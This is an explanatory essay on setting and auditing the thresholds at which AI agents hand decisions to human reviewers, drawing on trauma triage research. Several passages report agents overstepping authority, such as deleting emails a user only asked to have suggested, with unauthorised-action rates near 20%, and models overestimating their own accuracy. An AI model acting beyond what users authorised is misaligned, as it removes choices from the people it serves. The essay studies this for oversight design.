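# When AI agents should hand decisions to humans: setting, measuring and governing escalation thresholds

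## What escalation is, and why emergency triage is a useful comparison

Escalation is when an AI agent stops before acting and passes the decision to a person, the reviewer. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how readily it should escalate. An agent that seldom escalates will carry out its mistakes, while one that escalates at every doubt saves nobody any work, and reviewers may stop reading its requests. The escalation threshold sets a point between these extremes. If the estimated chance that the agent is right falls below the threshold, it hands the decision over.

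Emergency medicine has dealt with a similar trade-off for about fifty years. Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care, or how much they need, so that scarce specialist attention goes to those who need it most. The people who do it have little time and incomplete information, and they know they will sometimes err in each direction. Under-triage means giving a seriously ill or injured patient too low a priority, and over-triage means giving a patient a higher priority than they need. For an AI agent, the corresponding errors are missed escalations and unnecessary ones.

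### An agent at work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and use of tools instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs human input.

Anthropic gives the example of an expense claim. An employee asks the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and files the claim through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know what the cap is or what other rules might apply. It pauses and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again, though it could have guessed, perhaps by refiling the charge under another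 category.

That pause is easy to see, but the agent faced the same choice at every earlier step. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent calls a tool, gives an answer or commits a change, it implicitly chooses to act on its own judgement rather than ask for guidance. An agent that files a minibar bill under "meals" without asking has also decided not to escalate. Most such decisions leave no trace except the action itself, so they are much harder to count than the pauses.

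Something other than the agent's own uncertainty can trigger the stop. The instructions and guardrails around the model, which developers call the harness, might require it to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Users of Claude's apps can also choose whether to always allow, require approval for, or block each kind of action. Someone might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for each invitation before it goes out.

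### Questions, approvals and handovers

Escalations differ in how much of the work the agent hands over. With a clarifying question, the agent asks for a fact or a preference and keeps the task. With an approval request, the agent has chosen an action and needs a yes or no before taking it. The request can cover one step or a whole plan. Anthropic added a mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the user reviews and edits the full plan in advance, because people sometimes tune out repeated prompts. In a full handover, a person takes over the task, or the difficult part of it, and finishes it. In the expense example, these would be a question about the cap, a request to submit the hotel bill as an exception, and a transfer of the claim to someone in the finance department. UiPath's *Escalations*, the documentation for the company's automation product, describes similar requests for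 validation, approval or manual assistance.

Whichever form escalation takes, the reviewer must be able to make a decision. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of agent designs, lists the reviewer's needs as the relevant evidence, the proposed action, the unresolved uncertainty, and the authority to pause, reject or resume the work.

Refusal and escalation are often mentioned together. The document that shapes Claude's training, for example, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. But an agent that refuses has made the decision itself, while one that escalates leaves it to someone else. Counting refusals as escalations therefore overstates how often an agent consults people.

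When a person stops the agent, that is an interruption rather than an escalation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the two using 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code and 500,000 completed turns, with Claude classifying the reasons. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval before taking an action (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

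Some of those corrections were presumably missed escalations that a user happened to catch. Some of the stops, in turn, may not have been escalations. In 21% of them the agent asked for diagnostic information or test results, which may give the user a task rather than a decision. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some ability to recognize its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. To find out, someone has to establish which decisions needed a person, because a count of pauses doesn't show that.

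### Three kinds of triage

In field triage, an ambulance crew at the scene of an injury chooses between an ordinary hospital and a trauma centre, which is equipped for severe injuries but may be farther away. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* that this is difficult because crews have minimal time and limited diagnostic information, and most of their patients have minor injuries. Even after excluding patients whom an ordinary hospital sent straight home, they counted only 37,174 severe injuries among 281,268 patients in Ontario.

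American crews work from a written guideline that dates from 1976. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) presents its most recent revision. The criteria fit on one page, the American College of Surgeons' *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients 2021*. A red box lists signs of high risk, such as a suspected pelvic fracture or an inability to follow commands, and a yellow box lists signs of moderate risk, such as a fall from more than ten feet. The last line leaves room for judgement: "If concerned, take to a trauma center."

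A hospital must also decide whether to call out a trauma team. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* (Buljo, Thorsen and Geisner, 2026) describes Norway's team as having at least seven members, including two surgeons, an anaesthesiologist and a radiographer. All of them leave other work to meet one patient. The national criteria for calling out the team cover physiology, anatomical injury, the mechanism of the injury, and patient factors such as age.

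*Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway* (Hoås, Majeed and colleagues, 2024) reports that Scandinavian hospitals took the American rules for choosing a patient's hospital and used them, more or less unadjusted, to decide when to call a trauma team. Newgard and colleagues state that their guideline is not meant for that purpose. The two decisions concern the same patients but commit different resources, so a rule that suits one may suit the other badly. An escalation rule copied from one AI agent's job to another's can be a poor fit for the same reason.

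In an emergency department, a nurse sorts patients as they arrive. Many American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The nurse considers whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, whether the presentation is high-risk, how many kinds of resource the visit will probably require, and whether the vital signs are worrying. Here triage sets the order of treatment, so under-triage usually leads to delay. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) warns that nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels according to the beds available instead of the patient's condition alone. An agent's operator can make the same mistake by treating a decision as safe to leave with the agent because no reviewer is free.

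### The four outcomes

With the five levels of the emergency department reduced to two, all these settings share one structure. The case either needed the higher level of attention or did not, and the person or system doing the sorting either sent it there or did not. For an agent the outcomes are these:

| | The agent escalated | The agent kept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision needed a human** | Warranted escalation | Missed escalation (under-triage) |
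| **The decision did not need a human** | Unnecessary escalation (over-triage) | Rightly kept decision |

Aarsland, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and demography of low energy fall injuries*, filled in such a table using ten years of trauma registry records from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway. The patients were over 60 and had fallen less than a metre. Injuries counted as severe if they scored above 15 on the Injury Severity Score, which registrars apply after the event. A trauma team met 47 of the severely injured patients but not the other 43, and 204 of the remaining patients but not the other 92.

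Both kinds of error were common in the same group of patients. Calling the team more readily would have caught some of the 43 but added to the 204, and calling it less readily would have done the reverse. Only criteria that distinguished the two kinds of patient more accurately could have reduced both numbers. Similarly, moving an escalation threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, without making the agent better at recognising which decisions need a person.

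The 92 is also too low. The registry included every patient who was met by a team but left out those with lesser injuries who were not, so it missed many correct decisions not to call a team. Agent records are prone to a similar gap, because someone sees each escalation, but a decision the agent keeps, right or wrong, goes unnoticed until someone looks for it.

### What triage has to offer

Trauma systems state how much of each error they will tolerate. The American targets that Newgard and colleagues cite are at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage, which accepts wasted effort to avoid deaths. Norway also aims for under-triage below 5% but allows over-triage up to 50%. These limits appear to come more from professional consensus than from calculation. *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma* (Gianola, Castellini and colleagues, 2021) quotes the American College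 of Surgeons' 2006 wording, "it was generally agreed". Even so, a stated tolerance lets people check performance against it and debate whether it is right.

Written criteria make such checks more informative because an investigator can tell whether the rule was bad or people failed to follow a good one. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* reports that 10 of the 16 severely injured patients who were not met by a trauma team had fulfilled at least one of the national criteria for calling it, so rewriting the criteria would have done little for those 10.

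Trauma systems also look for the patients they missed. *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system* treats the later assessment of whether a call-out was appropriate as a branch of triage, alongside the choice of hospital and team. In Stavanger, trained registrars manually review admissions that had no trauma team and add the more seriously injured patients to the registry. Without this review, the 43 missed patients would not have been counted.

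Triage is not successful enough to copy wholesale. Buljo and colleagues found that of 384 severely injured patients at a regional trauma centre, 44 had met none of the criteria that should each have been enough to summon the trauma team. Of the 1,802 patients who had met at least one, 1,462 were not severely injured. Both results miss the Norwegian goals by a wide margin. Designers of AI escalation can still borrow emergency medicine's method, including the habit of publishing figures like these.

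### Where the comparison breaks down

A paramedic decides where to take a patient by assessing the patient's blood pressure, the shape of the skull and the height of the fall, whereas an agent working to an escalation threshold often has to assess its own reliability. In experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a language model first made a prediction, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, then saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Whatever misled the model in the first step could mislead it again in the second. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, and that estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. Rules that depend on the action, such as the sum of money involved or whether anyone can undo the step, avoid part of this problem and are closer to what the paramedic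 uses.

Triage also depends on sending patients somewhere that will treat them better. For severe injuries, there is good evidence that this happens. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults had 20% lower in-hospital mortality at top-level trauma centres than at other hospitals, though they call the benefit less clear for older patients. A human reviewer may not be better than the agent that escalates. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), an AI agent graded the urgency of cases among patients under remote monitoring, and in 17 cases it chose a level at least two steps more severe than the majority of human raters had. Two physicians then regraded those cases independently. One agreed with the human majority in two cases, the other in one. The sample is small and includes only cases that the agent rated as more urgent, so it can't show whether the agent missed emergencies,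 but it does show that a human majority can be less reliable than an agent. If a reviewer is worse at a task than the agent, escalation takes time and may also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so whoever sets the threshold has to measure how reviewers perform.

Agents' errors also cluster in a way that the errors of separate nurses and crews usually do not. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California, all using the same index. The rate of under-triage differed threefold between departments. Differences between patients may explain some of that, but the index also relies on nurses' judgement, which varies. A nurse who misjudges a certain kind of patient does so only on her own shifts, and a colleague may assess the next such patient correctly.

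Copies of one agent share a model and its biases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 points when judging whether online comments were toxic. A company running a thousand copies could expect all of them to escalate loan decisions needlessly and to be overconfident about comments.

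Agents and medical staff differ here only in degree, because people who follow the same criteria also share the blind spots in those criteria. Newgard and colleagues report that half of seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centres. But one missed escalation by an agent is stronger evidence of a pattern than one miss by a nurse, so an auditor who finds one has reason to look for the same case wherever other copies of the agent are running.

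## Defining which decisions needed a human

To report a missed escalation, an auditor must first judge that a person should have made the decision. The test the auditor uses to judge this is the reference standard, and nobody can compute an error rate without one. Reasonable people can choose different standards, which produce different error rates for the same decisions. Trauma care shows how large the difference can be.

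### Severity of injury and need for treatment

Trauma researchers usually count a patient as having needed a trauma centre or trauma team if the patient's Injury Severity Score (ISS) exceeds 15. To calculate it, a trained coder grades every injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 for a minor injury to 6 for one that nobody could survive. The coder takes the highest grade in each of the three worst-injured regions of the body, squares these grades and adds them up:

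ISS = a² + b² + c²

A single grade 4 injury scores 16 and counts as severe, but three grade 2 injuries in different regions score 12 and do not. *Calculating trauma triage precision* (Lossius, Rehn and colleagues, 2012) traces the threshold to a large American study in which scores above 15 were associated with a risk of death of at least 10%.

The score counts only one injury per region, so a patient with two grade 3 head injuries scores 9. The New Injury Severity Score (NISS) uses the three worst injuries wherever they are, and gives the same patient 18. Both scores depend on how thoroughly doctors looked, because a patient who had few scans may have injuries that nobody graded.

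Fuller, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *Injured patients who would benefit from expedited major trauma centre care*, make the more basic objection that severity is the wrong measure for deciding where to send a patient. No trauma centre can treat decapitation, though it is a severe injury, and some patients with high severity scores do well in an ordinary hospital. A Swedish study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, shows how much severity and the need for urgent treatment can differ. Of the 102 patients who counted as over-triaged by NISS, 21 (about 21%) needed an emergency intervention, compared with about 11% of the 47 who counted as under-triaged.

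The Need For Trauma Intervention (NFTI) criteria define need by treatment instead. *Evaluating age-based vital sign cutoffs for pediatric trauma* lists six criteria, any one of which is enough: a transfusion of red blood cells within 4 hours of arrival, surgery within 90 minutes, an image-guided procedure within 90 minutes, mechanical ventilation within three days, at least three days in intensive care, or death in hospital within 60 hours. According to *Avoiding Cribari gridlock 2*, the usual method based on ISS needs manual case reviews to make up for its inadequacies. A tool that added NFTI to this method performed better on data from 97,282 encounters at 38 American trauma centres.

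The treatment a patient received is also a flawed guide, because it reflects what doctors chose to do. Fuller and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary hospitals sometimes remove a damaged spleen that most trauma centres would have left in place. Under a standard based on treatment, that inappropriate operation counts as proof that the patient needed a trauma centre.

Fuller and colleagues convened a panel of 17 clinicians, who agreed to define which patients needed a trauma centre by whether they would benefit from one. The definition includes patients who need urgent interventions, have a serious single injury, or have several lesser injuries that are serious in combination. It excludes people whom a trauma centre couldn't help or who had declined such care in advance. By the same reasoning, whether an AI agent's decision needed a human would depend on whether a person would have improved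 it, rather than on how much was at stake.

### The same patients under several definitions

Lossius and colleagues took 1,384 patients from the Stavanger trauma registry and applied eight definitions of major trauma to them. The trauma team's call-outs stayed the same throughout; only the definition changed. Five of the results were:

| Definition of major trauma | Patients who met it | Share of these whom the team did not meet | Share of call-outs that were for other patients |
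|---|---|---|---|
| ISS above 15 | 470 | 23.4% | 66.9% |
| NISS above 15 | 585 | 28.4% | 61.5% |
| NISS above 15, death within 30 days, a penetrating wound to a vital area, or heavy use of intensive care | 641 | 27.8% | 57.5% |
| Death within 30 days or a penetrating wound to a vital area | 132 | 12.9% | 89.4% |
| Death within 30 days, a penetrating wound to a vital area, or heavy use of intensive care | 313 | 15.3% | 75.7% |

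Switching from ISS to NISS raised the number of major trauma patients by 24%, but the differences in error rates were within statistical uncertainty. Dropping the injury scores had a much larger effect. When only deaths and penetrating wounds counted as major trauma, the hospital's apparent miss rate was less than half its rate under NISS, but nearly nine in ten call-outs appeared unnecessary. A manager could therefore have lowered the reported miss rate by redefining major trauma. Lossius and colleagues doubt that the two narrowest definitions are useful, because so few patients meet them.

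Fakhry, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *A New Definition of Major Trauma*, compared severity with treatment in 2.7 million American patients. They found that 17.5% had an Injury Severity Score (ISS) above 15, 11.3% received an urgent intervention such as a transfusion or surgery to stop bleeding, and 22.0% met at least one of these tests, so only 6.8% met both. They propose counting anyone who meets either test as major trauma, which captured up to 26% more hospital deaths than one test alone. Any wider definition will capture more deaths, but this one also separated survivors from non-survivors slightly better.

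### The Kaiser Permanente study

Emergency departments need a different standard because most of their patients have no major injury. Sax and colleagues built one for their Californian study, which covered 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 emergency departments run by the health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente. Nobody could review that many visits by hand, so they turned clinical judgement into rules that a computer could apply to electronic health records.

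Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote the rules using a modified Delphi technique, a structured way for experts to reach agreement. They sorted drugs, procedures and other events into four grades. The top grade covered lifesaving measures within an hour of arrival, such as invasive ventilation, and death in the department. The second covered the same events later in the visit, along with a list of critical drugs. The computer then compared the most critical event of each visit, and the number of types of resource used, with the urgency level the triage nurse had assigned. For example, a patient assigned to the middle level counted as under-triaged if they had any event in the top two grades, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two types of resource.

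To check the rules, the clinicians read more than 400 records over several rounds. They continued until the computer captured over 95% of events accurately and they agreed with over 90% of its verdicts. Pairs of them then reviewed 200 randomly chosen records without seeing the computer's verdicts, and their judgements matched it 96% of the time. The remaining disagreements concerned things the records captured poorly, such as pain, long consultations and psychosocial difficulties. The reviewers belonged to the team that wrote the rules, so other clinicians might have judged the records differently.

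By this standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage figure is a share of all visits, few of which involved critical illness. Of the patients who went on to have an event in the top two grades, nurses had placed only 65.9% in the two most urgent levels. The other third included people with strokes that required clot-dissolving drugs, whom nurses had assigned to level 4 of 5. A department where one patient in a hundred is critically ill could miss every one of them and still report under-triage of 1%. Similarly, an agent that makes thousands of routine decisions can have a low rate of missed escalations even if it fails to escalate many of the decisions that needed a human.

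Conversely, the study's figures imply that only about one in nine of the patients in the two most urgent levels had such an event. The nurses could still have been right about the rest, because someone with chest pain may deserve prompt attention even if the tests then find nothing.

Small choices in the standard had a large effect on how many errors were counted. The list of critical drugs included concentrated dextrose, a treatment for low blood sugar. Middle-level patients who received it accounted for 11,984 cases, about a fifth of the under-triage that the researchers considered meaningful. Leaving this drug off the list would have noticeably reduced the under-triage reported. Sax and colleagues note that the share of wrongly triaged patients ranged from 12% to 45% in earlier studies of the same index, depending on the definition.

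### Four standards for an agent's decisions

The simplest standard for judging an agent's action is whether it caused harm. As with the severity score, people can often agree on this afterwards, but it doesn't show whether a human should have made the decision. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some of them itself. She loses nothing important, so an auditor who looks only for harm would find no fault. Such cases are common. In paired tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 17.9% of runs when the action did direct harm and in 20.8% when it didn't.

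Another standard is whether an informed reviewer would have changed the action. This comes closest to the British panel's idea of benefit, and it defines what counts as right when an operator sets an escalation threshold. But the reviewer can be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treated recorded human decisions as the truth, so an agent that disagreed with a lender about a loan was wrong by definition. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reports a re-examination of 20 records on which a person and a model had disagreed about an agent's permissions. The researchers attributed 10 disagreements to human error and 8 to model error, and found 2 ambiguous.

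An auditor can instead ask whether the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. To test this, Zhang and colleagues wrote an "authorization contract" for each task, listing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it and the specific actions that would overstep it. They based the contracts on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. This standard covers the deleted emails but not mistakes an agent makes within its authority, such as paying an approved invoice twice.

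People also read instructions more loosely than a contract suggests. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed three computer-science students pairs of scenarios. The agent proposed the same action in both, but the user had requested it in only one. The share of votes for going ahead was 80.6% when the user had requested the action and 52.8% when the user had asked for something narrower, though the majority still let the agent act in 8 of the 12 narrower cases.

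Finally, some decisions depend on something only the user can settle, such as a preference or what they meant. If a user says to archive the final report and two files have that name, even a highly skilled agent cannot know which one to move. Taken literally, this standard would cover nearly every task, because almost all leave open some choice of wording or layout that the user could make but would rather not. People disagree about whether the agent should ask even when a necessary fact is missing. Pochampally wrote 12 such scenarios, and a majority of the students favored asking in only 8 of them.

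The same decision can get quite different verdicts under these standards. The first of the four decisions below is the email case from Zhang and colleagues. The others adapt scenarios from Pochampally, with outcomes added for illustration.

| Decision | Caused harm? | Would an informed reviewer have changed it? | Exceeded authorisation? | Could only the user settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to suggest emails to archive or delete, the agent archives and deletes some. None mattered. | No | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
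| Asked to clean up generated files, the agent permanently deletes a thumbnail instead of moving it to the Trash. Nobody misses it. | No | Yes | Disputable | No |
| Asked to archive the final report, the agent finds two files with that name and picks one. It guesses correctly. | No | No | No | Yes |
| Told to move a meeting to 3 pm, the agent does so. A client overlooks the change, and the company loses an order. | Yes | No | No | No |

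A reviewer who checked only whether the emails mattered would accept the first action, but one who read the request would object. Reviewers could disagree about the thumbnail because "clean up" can reasonably include deletion. An auditor who judged by harm alone would report one missed escalation among the four, the moved meeting. Asking about it would probably have changed nothing because the user had already decided.

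The reviewer's judgement is the best main standard for setting a threshold, since the purpose of escalating is to get a better decision. Authorisation and the user's own preferences need separate labels, because a user may be entitled to make a choice even if they would have made the same one as the agent. An operator with written escalation rules can also count how often the agent broke them, as the Washington State Department of Health describes counting patients who met a hospital's criteria but got no trauma team. That count measures compliance, so it cannot show that a rule is bad.

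### Hindsight and disagreement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. A reviewer who knows about the lost order may insist that the agent should have checked with the client before moving the meeting. The Kaiser Permanente figures involve a form of hindsight, because the comparison assumes that nurses knew at triage exactly what each patient would need. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* uses a standard closer to what the nurse knew, because it includes each child's first vital signs and pain score as well as later treatment.

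For agents, the remedy is to hide the outcome from whoever labels the decision. Pochampally did this by asking the students to judge proposed actions that nobody had yet carried out. But a labeller who sees only what the agent saw won't know about information the agent failed to look up. If the agent never opened a file that contained a warning, the labeller should still see that file, because the agent could have read it.

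Labellers still disagree when the outcome is hidden from them. Pochampally's three students were unanimous on 79 of 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on 7. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people used the same policy document to judge whether agents had complied with it. They agreed 74% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.306. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), annotators judging whether an agent's changes to data were authorised answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings.

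Given these disagreements, an operator can trust the labels more for comparing two agents than for establishing that either misses, say, 5% of the decisions that needed a human. In Pochampally's study, one model's agreement score moved by as much as 25 percentage points depending on which student served as the reference, but the ranking of the ten models stayed much the same.

Dropping disputed cases keeps a benchmark clean, but in an audit it would make the agent look better than it is. The best-scoring model in Pochampally's study matched the students on 83.5% of the unanimous scenarios and only 62.0% of the split ones. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped several samples because more than one label was defensible. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, keep such cases and flag them as tough calls. They also score how far an agent went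 beyond its instructions separately from how serious the consequences were. With separate labels, an operator can recompute the error rates under each standard, as Lossius and colleagues did for trauma, and see whether a conclusion depends on the definition.

The Kaiser Permanente team's procedure needs little change to work for agents. An operator can write down the definitions, revise them against a few hundred real decisions, and test them on a fresh sample that reviewers label without seeing the first verdicts. At least some of those reviewers should be people who didn't help write the definitions.

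## Setting acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary escalation

Once an operator can tell which decisions needed a human, it has to choose how many missed and unnecessary escalations to accept. The best-known limits come from trauma care, which aims to keep under-triage below 5% and over-triage to no more than about 25 to 35%. Researchers often quote these figures but disagree about what they are percentages of. Under one common formula, an AI agent that never escalated anything could meet the 5% limit.

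### Where the tolerances came from

Both figures appear in the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014), which set the standards that American trauma centres had to meet for verification. The manual calls under-triage of less than 5% the "optimal goal", but the acceptable rate depends on which patients count as having needed a trauma centre. If they are patients who died of a potentially preventable cause at an ordinary hospital, the target is 1% or less. If they are patients with an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more who went to an ordinary hospital, the rate "could be as high as 5 percent". For over-triage, the manual reports that "most agree" on 25 to 35%. It gives no calculation for any of these numbers, and the 2006 edition also appealed to general agreement.

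The limits for under-triage and over-triage may rest on different definitions of need. In the manual's example over-triage calculation, a patient counted as needing the trauma centre if they died, had an operation, entered intensive care or stayed more than 48 hours. Many more patients meet that definition than reach a severity score of 16. Researchers usually use the severity score to measure both errors, so they may be holding hospitals to an over-triage limit that was based on the broader definition.

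The upper limit on over-triage also varies between papers. Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009), in *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, give the accepted range as 25 to 50%. Kang, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, give 25 to 30%. Nordestgaard, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*, also give 25 to 50%. A hospital with 45% over-triage would be within the accepted range in the first and third papers but above it in the second.

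The current edition of the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025) lists "over and under triage rates" among the things a trauma centre must review, but no longer sets limits for them. It does set numerical limits elsewhere. At the larger centres, for example, a trauma surgeon must reach the bedside within 15 minutes in at least 80% of the most urgent call-outs. The College tells hospitals to use the 2022 edition alone, so the 5% is now a convention, which Newgard and colleagues' field guideline still cites.

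The 2014 manual explains why it tolerates so much more over-triage than under-triage. An under-triaged patient may die or suffer lasting harm because treatment came late. An over-triaged patient usually comes to little medical harm, except in a disaster, but uses the trauma centre's money and staff time. Over-triage can still affect other patients because, as Rehn and colleagues point out, it can leave an area short of ambulances.

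### How much harm under-triage does

Rehn and colleagues studied 2,221 severely injured patients whom ambulances brought to Norway's largest trauma hospital between 2001 and 2007. No trauma team met 219 of them. Among patients with similar injury scores, the odds of dying within 30 days were 2.34 times as high for those without a team (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.43). The raw death rates were much closer, at 19% and 16%, and chance could explain that difference. The odds were not adjusted for age. About a third of the patients without a team were over 70, compared with 7% of the others, so age probably explains some of the extra deaths.

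The clearest evidence from emergency departments concerns delay. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions. When patients with bleeding around the brain received a drug to lower their blood pressure, doctors ordered it about 33 minutes later if a nurse had under-triaged the patient (118 minutes after arrival, compared with 85). Under-triaged patients with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, spent 64 minutes longer in the department before moving on to definitive care. Earlier studies put the risk of death from some of these tears at 0.5 to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin. The 2025 study did not measure whether the delays caused deaths.

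Under-triage made almost no difference for heart attacks, because nurses in these departments follow a protocol for recording the heart's electrical activity quickly. Doctors or nurses typically ordered the test within five minutes, whatever triage level the patient had been given.

Other evidence suggests that under-triage does less harm. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, the Swedish study of 2018 admissions, one of the 47 under-triaged patients died within 30 days, compared with 19 of the 116 whom the criteria had correctly selected for a full team. The under-triaged patients generally had less severe injuries, so the criteria had at least found most of the worst cases. *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients* (Hasler, Rauer and colleagues, 2021) found that 26% of patients in the Swiss trauma register had reached a major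 centre via a regional hospital, and that these patients were less likely to die than those who came directly. But the register omits patients who died at the regional hospital before a transfer, which makes the detour look safer than it was.

These studies justify a preference for over-triage, but they do not give a single figure for the harm of missing a patient. That harm varied with the condition and with the other safeguards in place to catch the mistake.

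### Four rates from the same four outcomes

Let W be the number of warranted escalations, U the unnecessary ones, M the missed ones, and K the decisions the agent rightly kept. An auditor can then calculate four error rates:

| Rate | Formula | Name in trauma research |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | M ÷ (M + W) | Under-triage (1 minus sensitivity) |
| Missed share of unescalated decisions | M ÷ (M + K) | Under-triage (matrix method) |
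| Unnecessary share of escalations | U ÷ (U + W) | Over-triage (matrix method; 1 minus positive predictive value) |
| False-alarm rate | U ÷ (U + K) | Over-triage (1 minus specificity) |

The matrix method comes from the 2014 manual and is also called the Cribari method, after one of the manual's editors. It sorts patients by whether they had major injuries and by whether they got a full trauma team, a limited team or none. Under-triage is the number of patients with major injuries who got a limited team or none, divided by all patients who got a limited team or none.

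Researchers combine these formulas in different ways. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage*, a simulation using American and Swedish registry data, uses the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Rehn and colleagues use the miss rate and the unnecessary share, because they couldn't count all the people with minor injuries for whom nobody had considered calling a team.

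Kang and colleagues report enough data on 2,438 patients at a Korean trauma centre to compare all four measures. When they applied the full set of field criteria, the miss rate was 30.0% and the missed share was 20.0%, while the unnecessary share was 48.6% and the false-alarm rate was 35.6%. Either of the first two figures could be reported as the under-triage rate, and either of the last two as the over-triage rate. The gaps are modest here only because 35% of the patients were severely injured, and they become much wider when few cases need the higher level of attention.

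### The TRAUMALERT study

Sweden has two levels of trauma alert. A full alert brings the whole trauma team, and a limited alert brings a surgeon to make the first assessment. New national criteria removed many of the reasons for calling a limited alert, mostly those based on how the accident happened. In the TRAUMALERT study, reported in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019) compared patients at five hospitals before and after the change.

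| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Limited alerts | 988 | 531 |
| Severely injured patients who got no full team | 50 of 93 (53.8%) | 39 of 79 (49.4%) |
| Under-triage by the matrix method | 50 of 1,037 (4.8%) | 39 of 551 (7.1%) |
| Over-triage by the matrix method | 107 of 150 (71.3%) | 104 of 144 (72.2%) |

Under the old criteria, these hospitals met the 5% target even though more than half of their severely injured patients got no full team. The denominator included the 50 missed patients and 987 people without severe injuries who had rightly gone without a full team. When the hospitals called limited alerts for fewer such people, the denominator shrank by almost half. The matrix figure then rose above 5%, even though the number of missed patients fell from 50 to 39. A hospital could lower the figure again by calling limited alerts for more people with minor injuries.

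The false-alarm rate has the same weakness, because its denominator also includes the easy cases. The published counts imply that the rate rose from 9.8% to 16.9%, even though the hospitals called three fewer unnecessary full teams.

Linder and colleagues consider the miss rate more robust for comparisons over time, but they note that nobody has defined an acceptable level for it. Their data can't show whether the new criteria changed it, because they planned the size of the study around the matrix figure and had fewer than 100 severely injured patients in each period. When they left out one hospital that had also changed who did the triage, the miss rate rose from 53.7% to 67.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the missed patients met a surgeon through a limited alert, and Linder and colleagues suspect that many with a single life-threatening injury would not have benefited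 from the full team, so a miss rate of about 50% does not mean that hospitals neglected half of the severely injured patients.

If the Swedish hospitals' rates had been exactly 5% and 35% under the new criteria, they would have missed about 28 patients and called about 50 teams unnecessarily, which is fewer than two unnecessary call-outs for each missed patient. The ratio is not seven to one because the two percentages have different denominators.

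Changing the formula without changing the limit creates another problem. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children, cites the criticism that the matrix method understates under-triage where minor injuries are common. The study uses the miss rate and the false-alarm rate instead, but still looks for the cutoff that comes closest to 5% and 35%, which were limits for the matrix method's formulas.

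### How far real systems are from the targets

Most published results miss the targets, often by a wide margin. The unnecessary share in the table below is the figure to compare with the 25 to 35% tolerance.

| Study | Patients | Miss rate | Missed share (matrix method) | Unnecessary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linder and colleagues | Five Swedish hospitals, new criteria | 49.4% | 7.1% | 72.2% |
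| *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* | Six Swedish hospitals, 2018 | 28.8% | 11.2% | 49.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | Korean trauma centre, 2016–18 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 48.6% |
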